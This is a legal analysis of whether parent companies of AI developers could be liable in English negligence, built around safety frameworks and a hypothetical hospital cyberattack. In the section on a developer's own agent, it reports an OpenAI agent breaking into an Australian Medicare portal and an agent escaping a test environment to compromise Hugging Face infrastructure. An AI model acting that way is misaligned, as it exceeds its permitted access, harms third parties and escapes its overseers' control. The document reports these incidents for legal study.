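A safety framework raises a question of parent liability only if one company writes it and another develops the model. The first step is therefore to find out which company in each group issued the framework and which trains the models.

Neither *Vedanta* nor *Okpabi* concerned software, so applying their reasoning to AI companies is an inference, although the companies' publications record some of the relevant facts.

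### Who issues the rules and who approves a release

Companies in six large American groups have published safety frameworks for their models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also dates from April, when Meta announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework (2026) from xAI, which makes the Grok models, took effect on 30 June. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's framework are undated.

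| Framework | Who is bound | Who decides on release | Oversight from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates. No role for Alphabet. |
| xAI | xAI LLC | Not stated | No role for SpaceX. |
| OpenAI | OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU | Left to a separate document | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives material updates "for oversight". |
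| Meta | Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance". |
| Microsoft | Microsoft, for its "first party" models | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | "independent internal audit and board oversight" |
| Amazon | Amazon, for models it develops | Senior leadership, in a "go/no-go decision" | An "Amazon-wide" governance programme. |

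Meta, Microsoft and Amazon look like the simple case. None has a parent company, and each wrote rules for its own models that leave release decisions to its own senior people. Someone injured by one of these models would bring an ordinary claim against the developer. Microsoft also applies its framework to some outside models that it has substantially retrained, but it does so as the company changing the model, not as the parent of the original developer.

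That reading is partly inference, because all three companies use their trade names without specifying which legal entity trains the models. If Amazon's researchers worked for a subsidiary, the senior leaders who make the go/no-go decision might belong to the parent. A claimant could then rely on Route 1 (shared management), using Amazon's own framework as evidence, and Amazon would have gained very little by dividing the business between two companies.

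### Alphabet, SpaceX and the OpenAI Foundation

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent is Alphabet. The laboratory wrote its framework in terms of Google, not Alphabet. For example, it defines an external deployment as a release "to entities outside of Google". Nothing in that text suggests that Alphabet has taken on any task, and owning Google does not give it one.

Google's position is less clear. It would be the parent in a claim like *Vedanta* if a subsidiary employed the researchers while Google wrote the framework, secured the weights and approved the release. According to the framework, Google's common security infrastructure protects the weights. But the "appropriate governance function" that must accept the remaining risk before a release could be a committee of the laboratory, Google or Alphabet. Frontier Risk's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety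 Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin". A claimant's lawyers would probably first ask who sits on the governance body and which company appointed them.

SpaceX is the clearest example of a parent separate from the developer. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that it acquired X.AI Holdings Corp., effective 2 February 2026. According to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm’s length*, which relays a Reuters report, SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary so that xAI's debts and legal exposure would stay separate. Nevada filings described in TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) also suggest that xAI stayed a separate company, since SpaceX appears to have formed a temporary company that merged into xAI's holding company, which survived.

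*Salomon* permits this arrangement, but SpaceX could still incur a duty by its own acts.

The June framework contains little evidence of such acts. xAI LLC issued it in its own name. The company commits to proceed with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not say who decides this. It also designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents. In the Brazilian dam case, the named owners of the dam's risks worked for BHP, not Samarco, which helped to establish BHP's responsibility. The list of xAI's risk owners will help SpaceX's defence if they all work for xAI, but would help the claimant if any work for SpaceX.

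SpaceX's share-offering document refers to "our next frontier models, including Grok-5", but it defines "our" to include SpaceX's subsidiaries. The phrase therefore does not show which company develops the models, which weakens a claimant's argument that SpaceX was holding itself out as the developer. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX also warned investors about the risks its xAI subsidiary faces under European, Californian and New York AI laws. Any company that owned shares in xAI and was offering its own shares to the public would have to consider such risks, so the warning is poor evidence that SpaceX manages them.

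Elon Musk's position as SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman makes the two companies harder to separate. Glitchwire's *xAI Is Dead, Long Live SpaceXAI* quotes his announcement that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", and *SpaceXAI Takes Off* (Ashraf, 2026) dates the announcement to 6 May. Yet xAI LLC published its framework nearly eight weeks later. If SpaceX absorbs the business completely, SpaceX will be the developer and the question of parent liability will disappear. While xAI remains separate, a judge who found that Musk had personally approved a Grok release would have to decide which company he was acting for. The Court of Appeal faced the same problem with the depot manager in *Thompson v Renwick*.

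The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit above the companies that run OpenAI's business. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU's code of practice. The Foundation's part in the framework is small. OpenAI's legal department runs the updates, and the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board receives the material changes.

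Receiving an amended policy falls well short of managing a release. A claimant would need further evidence against the Foundation, such as minutes showing that the committee told the operating company to tighten a safeguard or delay a launch. She would also need the separate Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI sets out how it decides on deployment.

The Irish company's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, so a European claimant might sue that company first. She could add OpenAI OpCo as a defendant if it had trained or tested the model. That claim would concern OpCo's own work, so she would not need to rely on *Vedanta*.

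### A framework that the parent leaves its subsidiary to apply

A hypothetical case makes the four routes easier to compare. HoldCo and LabCo are British companies. HoldCo owns all the shares in LabCo, which trains AI models and sells access to them. Criminals use a LabCo model to break into the computers of a hospital in Leeds. The hospital has to postpone an urgent operation, and the patient is left permanently disabled. English law applies. Assume that LabCo was careless in releasing the model and that the criminals could not have carried out the attack without the model. LabCo has little money, so the patient also sues HoldCo.

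In the first version of the story, HoldCo has posted a short framework on its website. It requires every company in the group to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and take suitable precautions before a release. LabCo's scientists choose the tests, set the pass marks and decide when to release, and nobody at HoldCo looks at the results.

The patient's claim against HoldCo is weak. HoldCo did not share in any decision about the model, and it took no active steps to enforce the framework. Route 2 requires a defect in the policy, and a general instruction to test is not defective. HoldCo is in much the same position as Unilever, which required its Kenyan subsidiary to have a crisis plan and left the local managers to write it.

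The claim might fail at an early hearing. With only the website as evidence, the judge would have little reason to expect disclosure to add to the patient's case. The judge would have a much better reason if a former LabCo researcher stated that HoldCo's staff used to comment on test results.

If the case reached disclosure, the drafts of LabCo's testing plan would settle who chose the tests. The patient's lawyers should also look for requests by LabCo to depart from the framework, because a subsidiary that had to ask HoldCo for an exemption was not really free to apply the rules as it saw fit. They should also look for HoldCo's instructions about computing power, which laboratories need for safety tests as well as for training. Setting a yearly budget for chips is an ordinary matter for a shareholder, but telling LabCo to stop a particular safety test so that training could finish sooner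 would be a decision about that model.

### A parent committee that approves every release

In the second version, five HoldCo executives form a release committee. LabCo sends them a safety report on each new model and cannot sell access until they agree.

This is the patient's strongest claim. The relevant activity is deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, and HoldCo shares that decision with LabCo. Route 1 applies directly, and Route 3 also applies if the committee uses its power to make LabCo follow the framework. The claim would almost certainly go to trial, and the patient would have a good chance of establishing a duty if the committee had examined the safety evidence. In the BHP case, BHP's appointees could not vote for Samarco's expansion until BHP's own board had agreed. Brazilian law governed that claim, but an English judge could give similar evidence considerable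 weight.

HoldCo might reply that the committee looked only at the price, the launch date and the advertising. That would weaken the claim, because the executives would have been managing sales rather than safety. But it would not fully answer the claim, because Lady Justice Arden accepted in *Chandler v Cape* that a parent's intervention in trading could be enough.

HoldCo might also argue that the executives were acting for LabCo when they sat on the committee. That argument could succeed if they were LabCo directors and the committee belonged to LabCo's board. It is unconvincing if HoldCo's board created the committee, chose its members and received its minutes.

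A committee that approved everything in ten minutes is harder to classify. HoldCo could argue that LabCo made the real decision and that the executives merely gave a shareholder's consent. But HoldCo had reserved the final decision on safety for itself. If the court found a duty, such a quick approval would be strong evidence of carelessness.

Even a strong claim of this kind has limits. If thieves stole the weights from LabCo's servers and ran their own copy, the patient's complaint would be about security, in which the release committee had no part. The committee's work may also exclude internal use. Google DeepMind, for instance, requires approval before it externally deploys a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but not before it uses the same model internally. A HoldCo committee with a similar remit would have no part in what LabCo's own staff did with an unreleased model.

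The committee's terms of reference, the papers it received and its minutes would settle most of these points. If the committee even once delayed a model or insisted on another safeguard, that would prove that LabCo could not simply ignore it. Drafts of the safety reports also matter, as the altered audit rating in the BHP case showed.

### A parent that claims oversight it never exercised

In the third version there is no committee. HoldCo says on its website that its board oversees the safety of every model in the group. In fact, the board has never discussed a model, and LabCo decides everything itself.

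The patient would rely on Route 4. The announcement should be enough to get her past an early hearing, because she could reasonably expect the board's papers to show whether the oversight was real. Her prospects at trial are uncertain because she had never seen the website, and no English court has decided whether a claimant must have relied on such a statement.

The patient's best evidence would come from LabCo. Suppose its safety team had arranged for outside specialists to examine the model, then cancelled because LabCo's managers believed that HoldCo's board would commission its own examination. The patient would have lost a protection because of what HoldCo said. If the managers had always known that the board did nothing, HoldCo's announcement would not have affected what they did, and she would probably lose.

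The patient would also have to establish what HoldCo had promised, because "oversight" is a broad term. A board can oversee safety by receiving a yearly report that testing procedures exist and that staff follow them, without forming a view on any model. Meta's and Microsoft's references to their boards are consistent with that limited role. HoldCo went further by mentioning every model, but it did not say that directors would review test results before a release. Her claim would be much stronger if it had.

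The board's agendas and minutes would show whether any oversight took place, and LabCo's emails about the cancelled examination would show whether anyone had relied on it. The lawyers should also ask for drafts of the announcement and for letters in which HoldCo repeated it to a regulator, which might have turned its attention to other matters as a result.

### A faulty threshold that the subsidiary copies

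In the last version, HoldCo's specialists write a detailed framework containing a test of 50 hacking tasks. LabCo must add strong safeguards to any model that solves 30 or more. The specialists took the threshold of 30 from an older test with easier tasks. On the new test, a model that can solve 10 is already dangerous. LabCo's model solves 20, so LabCo follows the rule and releases it without those safeguards.

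The facts match Lord Briggs's remarks about systemic errors in group guidelines. HoldCo wrote the wrong figure, LabCo used it without calculating its own, and LabCo would have added safeguards if the figure had been correct. Unlike the Nigerian claimants, the patient can identify the error. She has a respectable claim under Route 2, although no English court has yet found a parent liable after a trial on this basis alone. Her claim is stronger than in the third version because HoldCo's own mistake led LabCo to leave out safeguards.

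Real frameworks would rarely contain a number this useful to her. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "sufficient uplift", meaning enough extra help for an attacker to cause severe harm. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility. A subsidiary cannot follow wording like this as a matter of course, because somebody has to decide how much help is sufficient. If LabCo's scientists made that judgement, the mistake was theirs.

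Any number is more likely to be in an internal testing manual than in the published framework. Both of xAI's 2025 frameworks referred to "quantitative thresholds", but its June 2026 version describes benchmarks without giving pass marks. A claimant in the patient's position might therefore need disclosure before she could even describe the error.

HoldCo's specialists might also defend the figure as a reasonable judgement in a young science. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". That defence would be plausible if the specialists had considered the new test and chosen 12 instead of 10, but it fails because they copied the figure from the wrong test.

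The drafting history could decide the case. In an AI group, the subsidiary's scientists may well have written the parent's framework, because they know most about the models. If LabCo supplied the figure and HoldCo only published it, the patient would struggle to argue that LabCo had trusted HoldCo's expertise. Her lawyers would need the early drafts, the calculations behind the figure and any objections from researchers. They would also need LabCo's test report, to confirm that its staff applied the threshold as written.

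### Why the reasoning about mines and pipelines may carry over

These are ordinary negligence claims, so a claimant does not need a special rule for AI. She can argue that an AI group has the same features that made the claims against Vedanta and Shell arguable: a known danger, mandatory standards and expertise in the parent company.

A parent's knowledge of the danger is easier to prove in an AI case than it was in Okpabi. The UK Supreme Court recorded that the claimants relied on Shell's own publications, visits by its senior executives, and decades of reports by bodies such as Greenpeace and the World Bank to show that the parent knew about the spills. In an AI case, the developer may itself have described the danger. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the possibility that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. A parent that published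 such a definition could hardly claim that it had never considered people outside the company.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Using such criteria does not create a duty of care, but it makes it harder for a parent company to argue that AI is too unlike mining for the same principles to apply.

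Many of the rules are also worded as requirements. Amazon commits not to deploy a model above its danger thresholds without appropriate safeguards, and Microsoft commits to pause development if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. A parent that imposed such terms on a subsidiary would leave it less freedom than one that made a general request to be careful. As with Shell's engineering standards, much would depend on whether the parent enforced the terms.

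Expertise is the weakest of these similarities because it varies between groups. A subsidiary that relied on Google's security staff to protect its model weights could fairly say that Google had the greater security expertise. SpaceX bought a company that was already building frontier models, and SpaceX's rocket engineers may know little about testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon. On expertise, SpaceX may be closer to Unilever, which had no special knowledge of political violence in Kenya, than to Shell.

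### Why it may not

The most serious difficulty is the number and variety of possible victims. People who live beside a river can argue that a mine upstream puts them at particular risk. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Diplock limited the officers' duty to people with property near the place of detention that the escaping boys were likely to damage. A model sold over the internet can help a criminal attack a hospital, bank or factory anywhere. The patient in Leeds was no more exposed than millions of others, and a court cannot define the class of people owed a duty by how near they live to the danger, as it can for a pipeline.

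She could answer that English law does protect large classes of strangers. The ginger beer manufacturer in *Donoghue v Stevenson* did not know who would open the bottle. But the drink itself made the drinker ill, whereas a criminal attacked the hospital. The objection is much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If a LabCo model controlling a hospital's infusion pump gave the patient the wrong dose, the patient's position would be very like the ginger beer drinker's.

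Another difference is that an AI developer may have no operation in the place where its model does harm. SPDC's pipelines ran past the claimants' homes, while LabCo might have no employee within a hundred miles of Leeds. In the earlier cases, distance often helped the parents, because a local subsidiary could say that it understood the country and ran the site. That argument is weaker for HoldCo, because a parent needs no local knowledge to help decide whether to release a model. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the release decision may be the group's last chance to prevent misuse, because it cannot recall the copies.

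The claim is harder to prove without a local site. David Thompson could describe the manager who came from headquarters to take over his depot. The patient has seen nothing of how HoldCo and LabCo work together, so she depends even more on disclosure and evidence from former employees.

HoldCo's remaining argument is that its framework is voluntary and provisional. Being voluntary does not help much, because a person who assumes responsibility usually does so by choice. In any case, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework.

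The point about changing texts is stronger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and the laboratory expects the text "to evolve substantially". xAI has revised its framework faster. Its *Risk Management Framework* was dated 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025), a renamed version followed on 31 December (xAI, 2025), and the next took effect six months later. HoldCo could argue that nobody should treat one version of such a document as a lasting promise to protect the public.

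A court would look at the version of the framework in force when LabCo released the model, so it would not need to treat the framework as lasting. A later change could not undo a mistake that LabCo had already followed. Frequent revision might even count against HoldCo. If its specialists changed the thresholds every few months after studying LabCo's latest test results, they would be doing much more than posting a general policy on a website.

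## Breach, causation and loss when an AI system does harm

A parent that owes a duty of care is liable only if it was careless and its carelessness caused a loss that the law compensates. The hospital example assumed, in the patient's favour, that LabCo had been careless and that the criminals could not have committed their crime without its model. In a real claim, the patient would have to prove both points, and also that HoldCo itself had been careless.

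English courts have decided very little about AI and negligence. The fullest guide is a 130-page legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology. The taskforce published it in July 2026. It does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and lawyers have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the drafters concluded that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime.

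### How a court sets reasonable care

Judges ask what a reasonable company would have done in the defendant's position, given how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and what it would have cost to prevent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket club was not liable to a woman struck by a ball outside its ground, because balls had so rarely been hit that far. A company may still have to take expensive precautions against a rare event if it might cripple a hospital.

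The American judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose another month of testing would cost LabCo £2 million and cut the chance of a £500 million attack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The testing would reduce the expected loss by £5 million, so skipping it would be careless. English judges weigh these factors without the arithmetic, and nobody has dependable figures for the chance of an AI-assisted attack.

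HoldCo might reply that every other developer tests for the same length of time. That would help its defence but not decide the case. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American decision in which the court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. They infer that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice.

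### Departing from the company's own framework

The tugboat case concerned the practice of a whole industry. A claimant against HoldCo would also want to use HoldCo's own framework. Suppose the framework requires outside specialists to test each new model for four weeks, and the release committee approved this model after two. HoldCo broke its own rule, but that does not prove it was negligent.

An English court decides for itself what reasonable care requires. In *Esdale v Dover District Council* (2010), a woman tripped on a ledge in a path that was high enough to require repair under the council's own policy. She still lost, because the policy did not determine whether the path was reasonably safe. Outside standards can carry more weight than a defendant's own policy. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a man fell over a balustrade that was lower than the relevant British Standard recommended.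 The standard had no legal force, but the Court of Appeal treated it as strong evidence of sensible precautions because it recorded a professional consensus.

American states differ on how far a jury may use an internal rule. The California Supreme Court accepted in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that a police force's own safety rules could be evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what due care required. New York law is less favourable to claimants. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell onto another member of the audience. The opera house's policy was for ushers with torches to escort latecomers, but nobody had escorted him. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and that the breach is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

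If every broken promise in a safety policy proved negligence, a company could protect itself by promising less, and the public would be no safer. New York's approach sensibly tries to avoid this, but it is hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody has settled what reasonable care is. The best evidence of how long testing should take may be the frameworks themselves, so a judge cannot easily say that four weeks of testing exceeds reasonable care.

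The reasons behind HoldCo's rule would therefore matter more than the breach. If its specialists had written that two weeks of testing missed serious hacking abilities in earlier models, the committee would have known the danger and how to reduce it, and would struggle to justify stopping early. If somebody had chosen four weeks because it was a round number, the breach would prove little. The patient's case would also be stronger if the committee had always waited four weeks in the past and made an exception this time to beat a competitor's launch.

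Following the framework is no defence if the framework was drawn up carelessly. A committee that waited the full four weeks and then ignored an alarming result would also breach its duty, even though it had kept to the timetable.

### What would have happened if the committee had done its job

Suppose LabCo's safety report recorded that the model had helped testers break into a copy of a hospital network, and the committee approved the release in ten minutes without reading that page. The patient can prove carelessness, but she must also prove that she would probably have escaped injury if the committee had read the report properly. Lawyers call this the "but for" test.

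HoldCo's executives might testify that they would have approved the model anyway. The House of Lords dealt with a similar defence in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy who was having trouble breathing, and he suffered brain damage. She said that if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, the only treatment that would have prevented the damage. The Lords held that the family could win by proving either that she would have done so or that it would have been negligent not to. The family lost because a responsible body of medical opinion supported leaving the tube out.

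The patient can use the same two arguments. She might show from earlier minutes that the committee had always demanded extra filters after similar results. Failing that, she could argue that no reasonable committee would have released the model without them. If that is right, the executives' evidence about what they would have done does not help HoldCo.

She must then prove that the filters would have stopped these criminals. This may be easier to prove in AI litigation than in a pipeline case. If LabCo kept a log of the criminals' requests, an expert could submit the same requests to the model with the filters switched on and see which it refused. The experiment would not be conclusive, because criminals usually reword a refused request. Freshfields reports the taskforce's view that some AI systems may be too opaque to establish what would otherwise have happened, although this difficulty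 is not unique to AI.

A small difference in the experts' estimates could decide the claim. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital's delay deprived an injured boy of a 25 per cent chance of a good recovery, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing for that lost chance. If the filters had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the attack, the patient would receive no damages, and at 60 per cent she would receive full damages.

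HoldCo could also argue that the criminals would otherwise have used another developer's model. If an equally capable one was freely available, the committee's carelessness may have made no difference. The patient would need evidence that LabCo's model could do something the alternatives could not, which LabCo's own comparisons with competitors' models might provide.

English courts relax the "but for" test in a few situations. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker inhaled dust from two sources at a foundry, only one of which was his employer's fault. He won because the wrongful dust had materially contributed to his disease. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists material contribution among the subjects the taskforce expanded in its final statement. The doctrine might help someone whose mental illness grew worse over months of conversations with two companies' chatbots,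 but it would do little for the patient in Leeds, whose operation was postponed because of a single attack.

### When a criminal misuses the model

Even if the filters would have worked, HoldCo can argue that the criminals caused the injury. A free and deliberate act by someone else often breaks the chain of causation. The taskforce compares AI developers to a knife manufacturer, who knows that people can misuse knives but is generally not liable for a stabbing. Freshfields reports that a developer might be liable for misuse if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be.

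In its defence of the Nigerian claims, Shell argues that the communities cannot use its alleged systemic failings to hold it liable for damage caused largely by "endemic oil theft", according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*.

The argument is good if thieves drilled into a pipeline that no reasonable precautions could have protected. It is weaker if the operator knew that thieves kept returning to one stretch of pipe and left it unguarded. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked when he went out, and a thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay because he should have locked the door to guard against theft. *Dorset Yacht* applied similar reasoning to the young offenders.

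Shell's argument also does not cover everything that happens after a theft. The thief is responsible for drilling into the pipe, but if the operator carelessly leaves it running for two weeks, the operator may be responsible for much of the spilled oil. The communities would have to separate the damage caused by the theft from the damage caused by the operator's delay, and then connect the parent company to that delay.

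Both points apply to the hospital. If HoldCo's framework named cyberattacks as a danger and its committee existed partly to prevent them, HoldCo is closer to the decorator than to a maker of kitchen knives. But the decorator had agreed with his customer to look after one house, whereas the patient had no dealings with HoldCo. The claim would be easier to prove if LabCo's monitoring had detected the attack early and a HoldCo executive had told staff to leave the account open, because by then the danger would have been specific and HoldCo could have ended it.

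Kierans and colleagues would go further. They think AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems on the same principle that makes nuclear plant operators liable for harm by third parties when the operators' security was inadequate. The proposal has merit, particularly for stolen model weights, but it is weak evidence of what negligence law already requires, because legislatures have written special liability rules for nuclear power. In the United States, those rules also cap what the industry has to pay, as Kierans and colleagues explain.

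Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI and its affiliates have asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that they could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

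### When the developer's own agent does the damage

A developer cannot blame a criminal when its own system carries out the attack. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal holding statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models.

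OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or deleted anything. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

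Australian law would probably govern a claim over the breach, but the incident is a useful test of the English principles. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for the agent, because an AI tool is not a person. A claimant would have to identify human carelessness, such as giving the agent internet access without adequate safeguards or failing to watch what it did. Causation would then be much easier to prove than for the patient in Leeds. According to Freshfields, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

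Foreseeability depends on what the developer should have known at the time. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore says that OpenAI reported on 21 July, a month after the Medicare breach, that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer could hardly argue today that a similar intrusion was unforeseeable. Because the Medicare breach happened in June, before that report, a claimant would have to look at what OpenAI's staff had seen in earlier tests.

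Liability for the delay in reporting is a separate difficulty. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the government agency until 10 September. Suppose criminals had found the same weakness in late August and copied patients' records. OpenAI had not created the weakness, so under *Tindall* it might not be liable to the patients for staying silent. That would change if the agent had left behind something that let the criminals in.

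If a subsidiary ran such an agent, the claimant would need to show that the parent was involved in how the subsidiary used its agents internally. For example, the parent's security staff might have approved the agent's access to the internet.

### Injury, money, data and distress

The Medicare breach apparently caused little loss that a private person could claim for. Negligence protects some interests much better than others. The patient in Leeds suffered a physical injury, so if she proves the rest of her case, she can recover compensation for her disability, care and lost earnings. Someone whose house burns down because of a careless AI controller can recover the cost of rebuilding it.

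People who lose only money generally recover nothing. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the £1,767 of profit it lost on four more batches that it had no electricity to melt. If an attack with a LabCo model closed a port for a week, exporters' lost sales would be treated like the profit on those four batches. The main exception, from *Hedley Byrne*, protects people who relied on a defendant that had assumed responsibility towards them. Strangers to HoldCo could rarely show such reliance.

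Lost data is harder to classify. If an AI agent destroys a server by overheating it, the owner has suffered property damage. If the agent wipes the files but leaves the machine working, a court might call the loss purely economic. The Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that nobody can physically possess an electronic database, but that case concerned a right to withhold the database until a bill was paid, not negligence.

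Data protection law usually governs claims over stolen personal information. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer claimed £5,000 for distress after hackers attacked an electrical retailer. The High Court rejected his negligence claim because legislation already governed the retailer's duties and negligence does not compensate for anxiety alone. His claim under the data protection legislation could continue, but that legislation binds the company that controls or processes the data, which may not be the parent.

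Negligence law compensates distress only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. A person who becomes ill from seeing someone else hurt faces further limits. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that a close relative must normally have witnessed an accident, and that watching a patient die of a condition doctors had failed to treat is not enough. If the electrician's wife had seen the Manchester robot crush his leg and developed post-traumatic stress disorder, she could have a claim. The Leeds patient's daughter, who watched her mother decline after the postponed operation, probably would not.

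A claimant who cannot prove carelessness has few alternatives. Strict liability for defective products covers death, injury and damage to private property, but according to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks it is probably relevant only where AI is part of a physical product. The Manchester robot might therefore qualify, but a hacking model sold over the internet probably would not.

### Lawsuits against parents and affiliates of AI developers

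American claimants have already sued companies connected to AI developers, with mixed results. The most detailed ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and its two founders, along with Google and its parent, Alphabet.

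Google was not the parent of the developer, Character Technologies. The developer's founders had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded Character Technologies. Google later sold the company cloud computing in return for a note convertible into shares, and in 2024 made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

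The judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google on two grounds. First, Garcia plausibly alleged that Google supplied a defective component, because she said that the chatbot was built on Google's technology and that Google took a substantial part in integrating that technology. Second, she plausibly alleged that Google aided and abetted the developer's wrongdoing. That claim required actual knowledge and substantial help. The judge was willing to infer knowledge from internal reports in which Google's staff described dangers to users of LaMDA. Google's cloud services counted as substantial help because Google had fitted them to the developer's needs.

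These grounds differ from a *Vedanta* duty. English law has no general tort of aiding and abetting, and Garcia did not have to show that Google managed Character Technologies. But the reports helped Garcia to allege what Google knew, just as internal risk documents helped the claimants against BHP, and that should worry any parent that studies the dangers of its subsidiary's models.

The judge tested only Garcia's allegations, which had to be assumed true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not consider whether either company had fixed the problems after 2021, and that such evidence might have changed the result later. Google said it and Character.AI were "entirely separate", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026, the two companies settled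 lawsuits by several families without admitting liability, Fortune (2026) reports.

Alphabet left the *Garcia* case early at Garcia's request, so the judge did not decide whether a parent could be liable. In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed all the claims against Alphabet in a different lawsuit, over the use of copyrighted works to train Google's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Mealey's *Google AI Copyright Case Proceeds* (2025) describes them as vicarious liability claims, which in American copyright law require that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profited directly from it. Negligence has a different test, so the dismissal does not show that Alphabet could never owe a duty over the safety of Google's models.

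Alphabet is also a defendant in a claim by the father of a man who killed himself after using Google's Gemini chatbot. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google and Alphabet argue that a chatbot's changing output cannot be the subject of a product liability claim. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google also relies on the constitutional protection of free speech. Both arguments would protect the developer as much as its parent, so a court that accepted them could end the case without considering what Alphabet had done.

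Fortune reported that OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft were sued in December 2025 after a man whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly intensified committed a murder-suicide. To use the reasoning in *Vedanta* against a partner like Microsoft, a claimant would need evidence that the partner had taken part in decisions about the chatbot's safety.

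## How companies and lawmakers may respond

A parent company that takes part in safety decisions is easier to sue than one that stays out of them, so its lawyers may advise it to stay out. If many companies followed that advice, the law could help a few victims win compensation while making accidents more likely.

### The argument that liability discourages safety work

HoldCo, the parent in the hospital example, could reduce its exposure in several ways. It could replace its numerical threshold for hacking tests with a promise to use "appropriate" tests, which would leave claimants no figure to attack under Route 2. It could disband its release committee and leave LabCo to enforce the framework, which would remove the best evidence for Routes 1 and 3. It could also stop publishing anything about oversight, so nobody could use Route 4. Any of these changes might make LabCo's models more dangerous.

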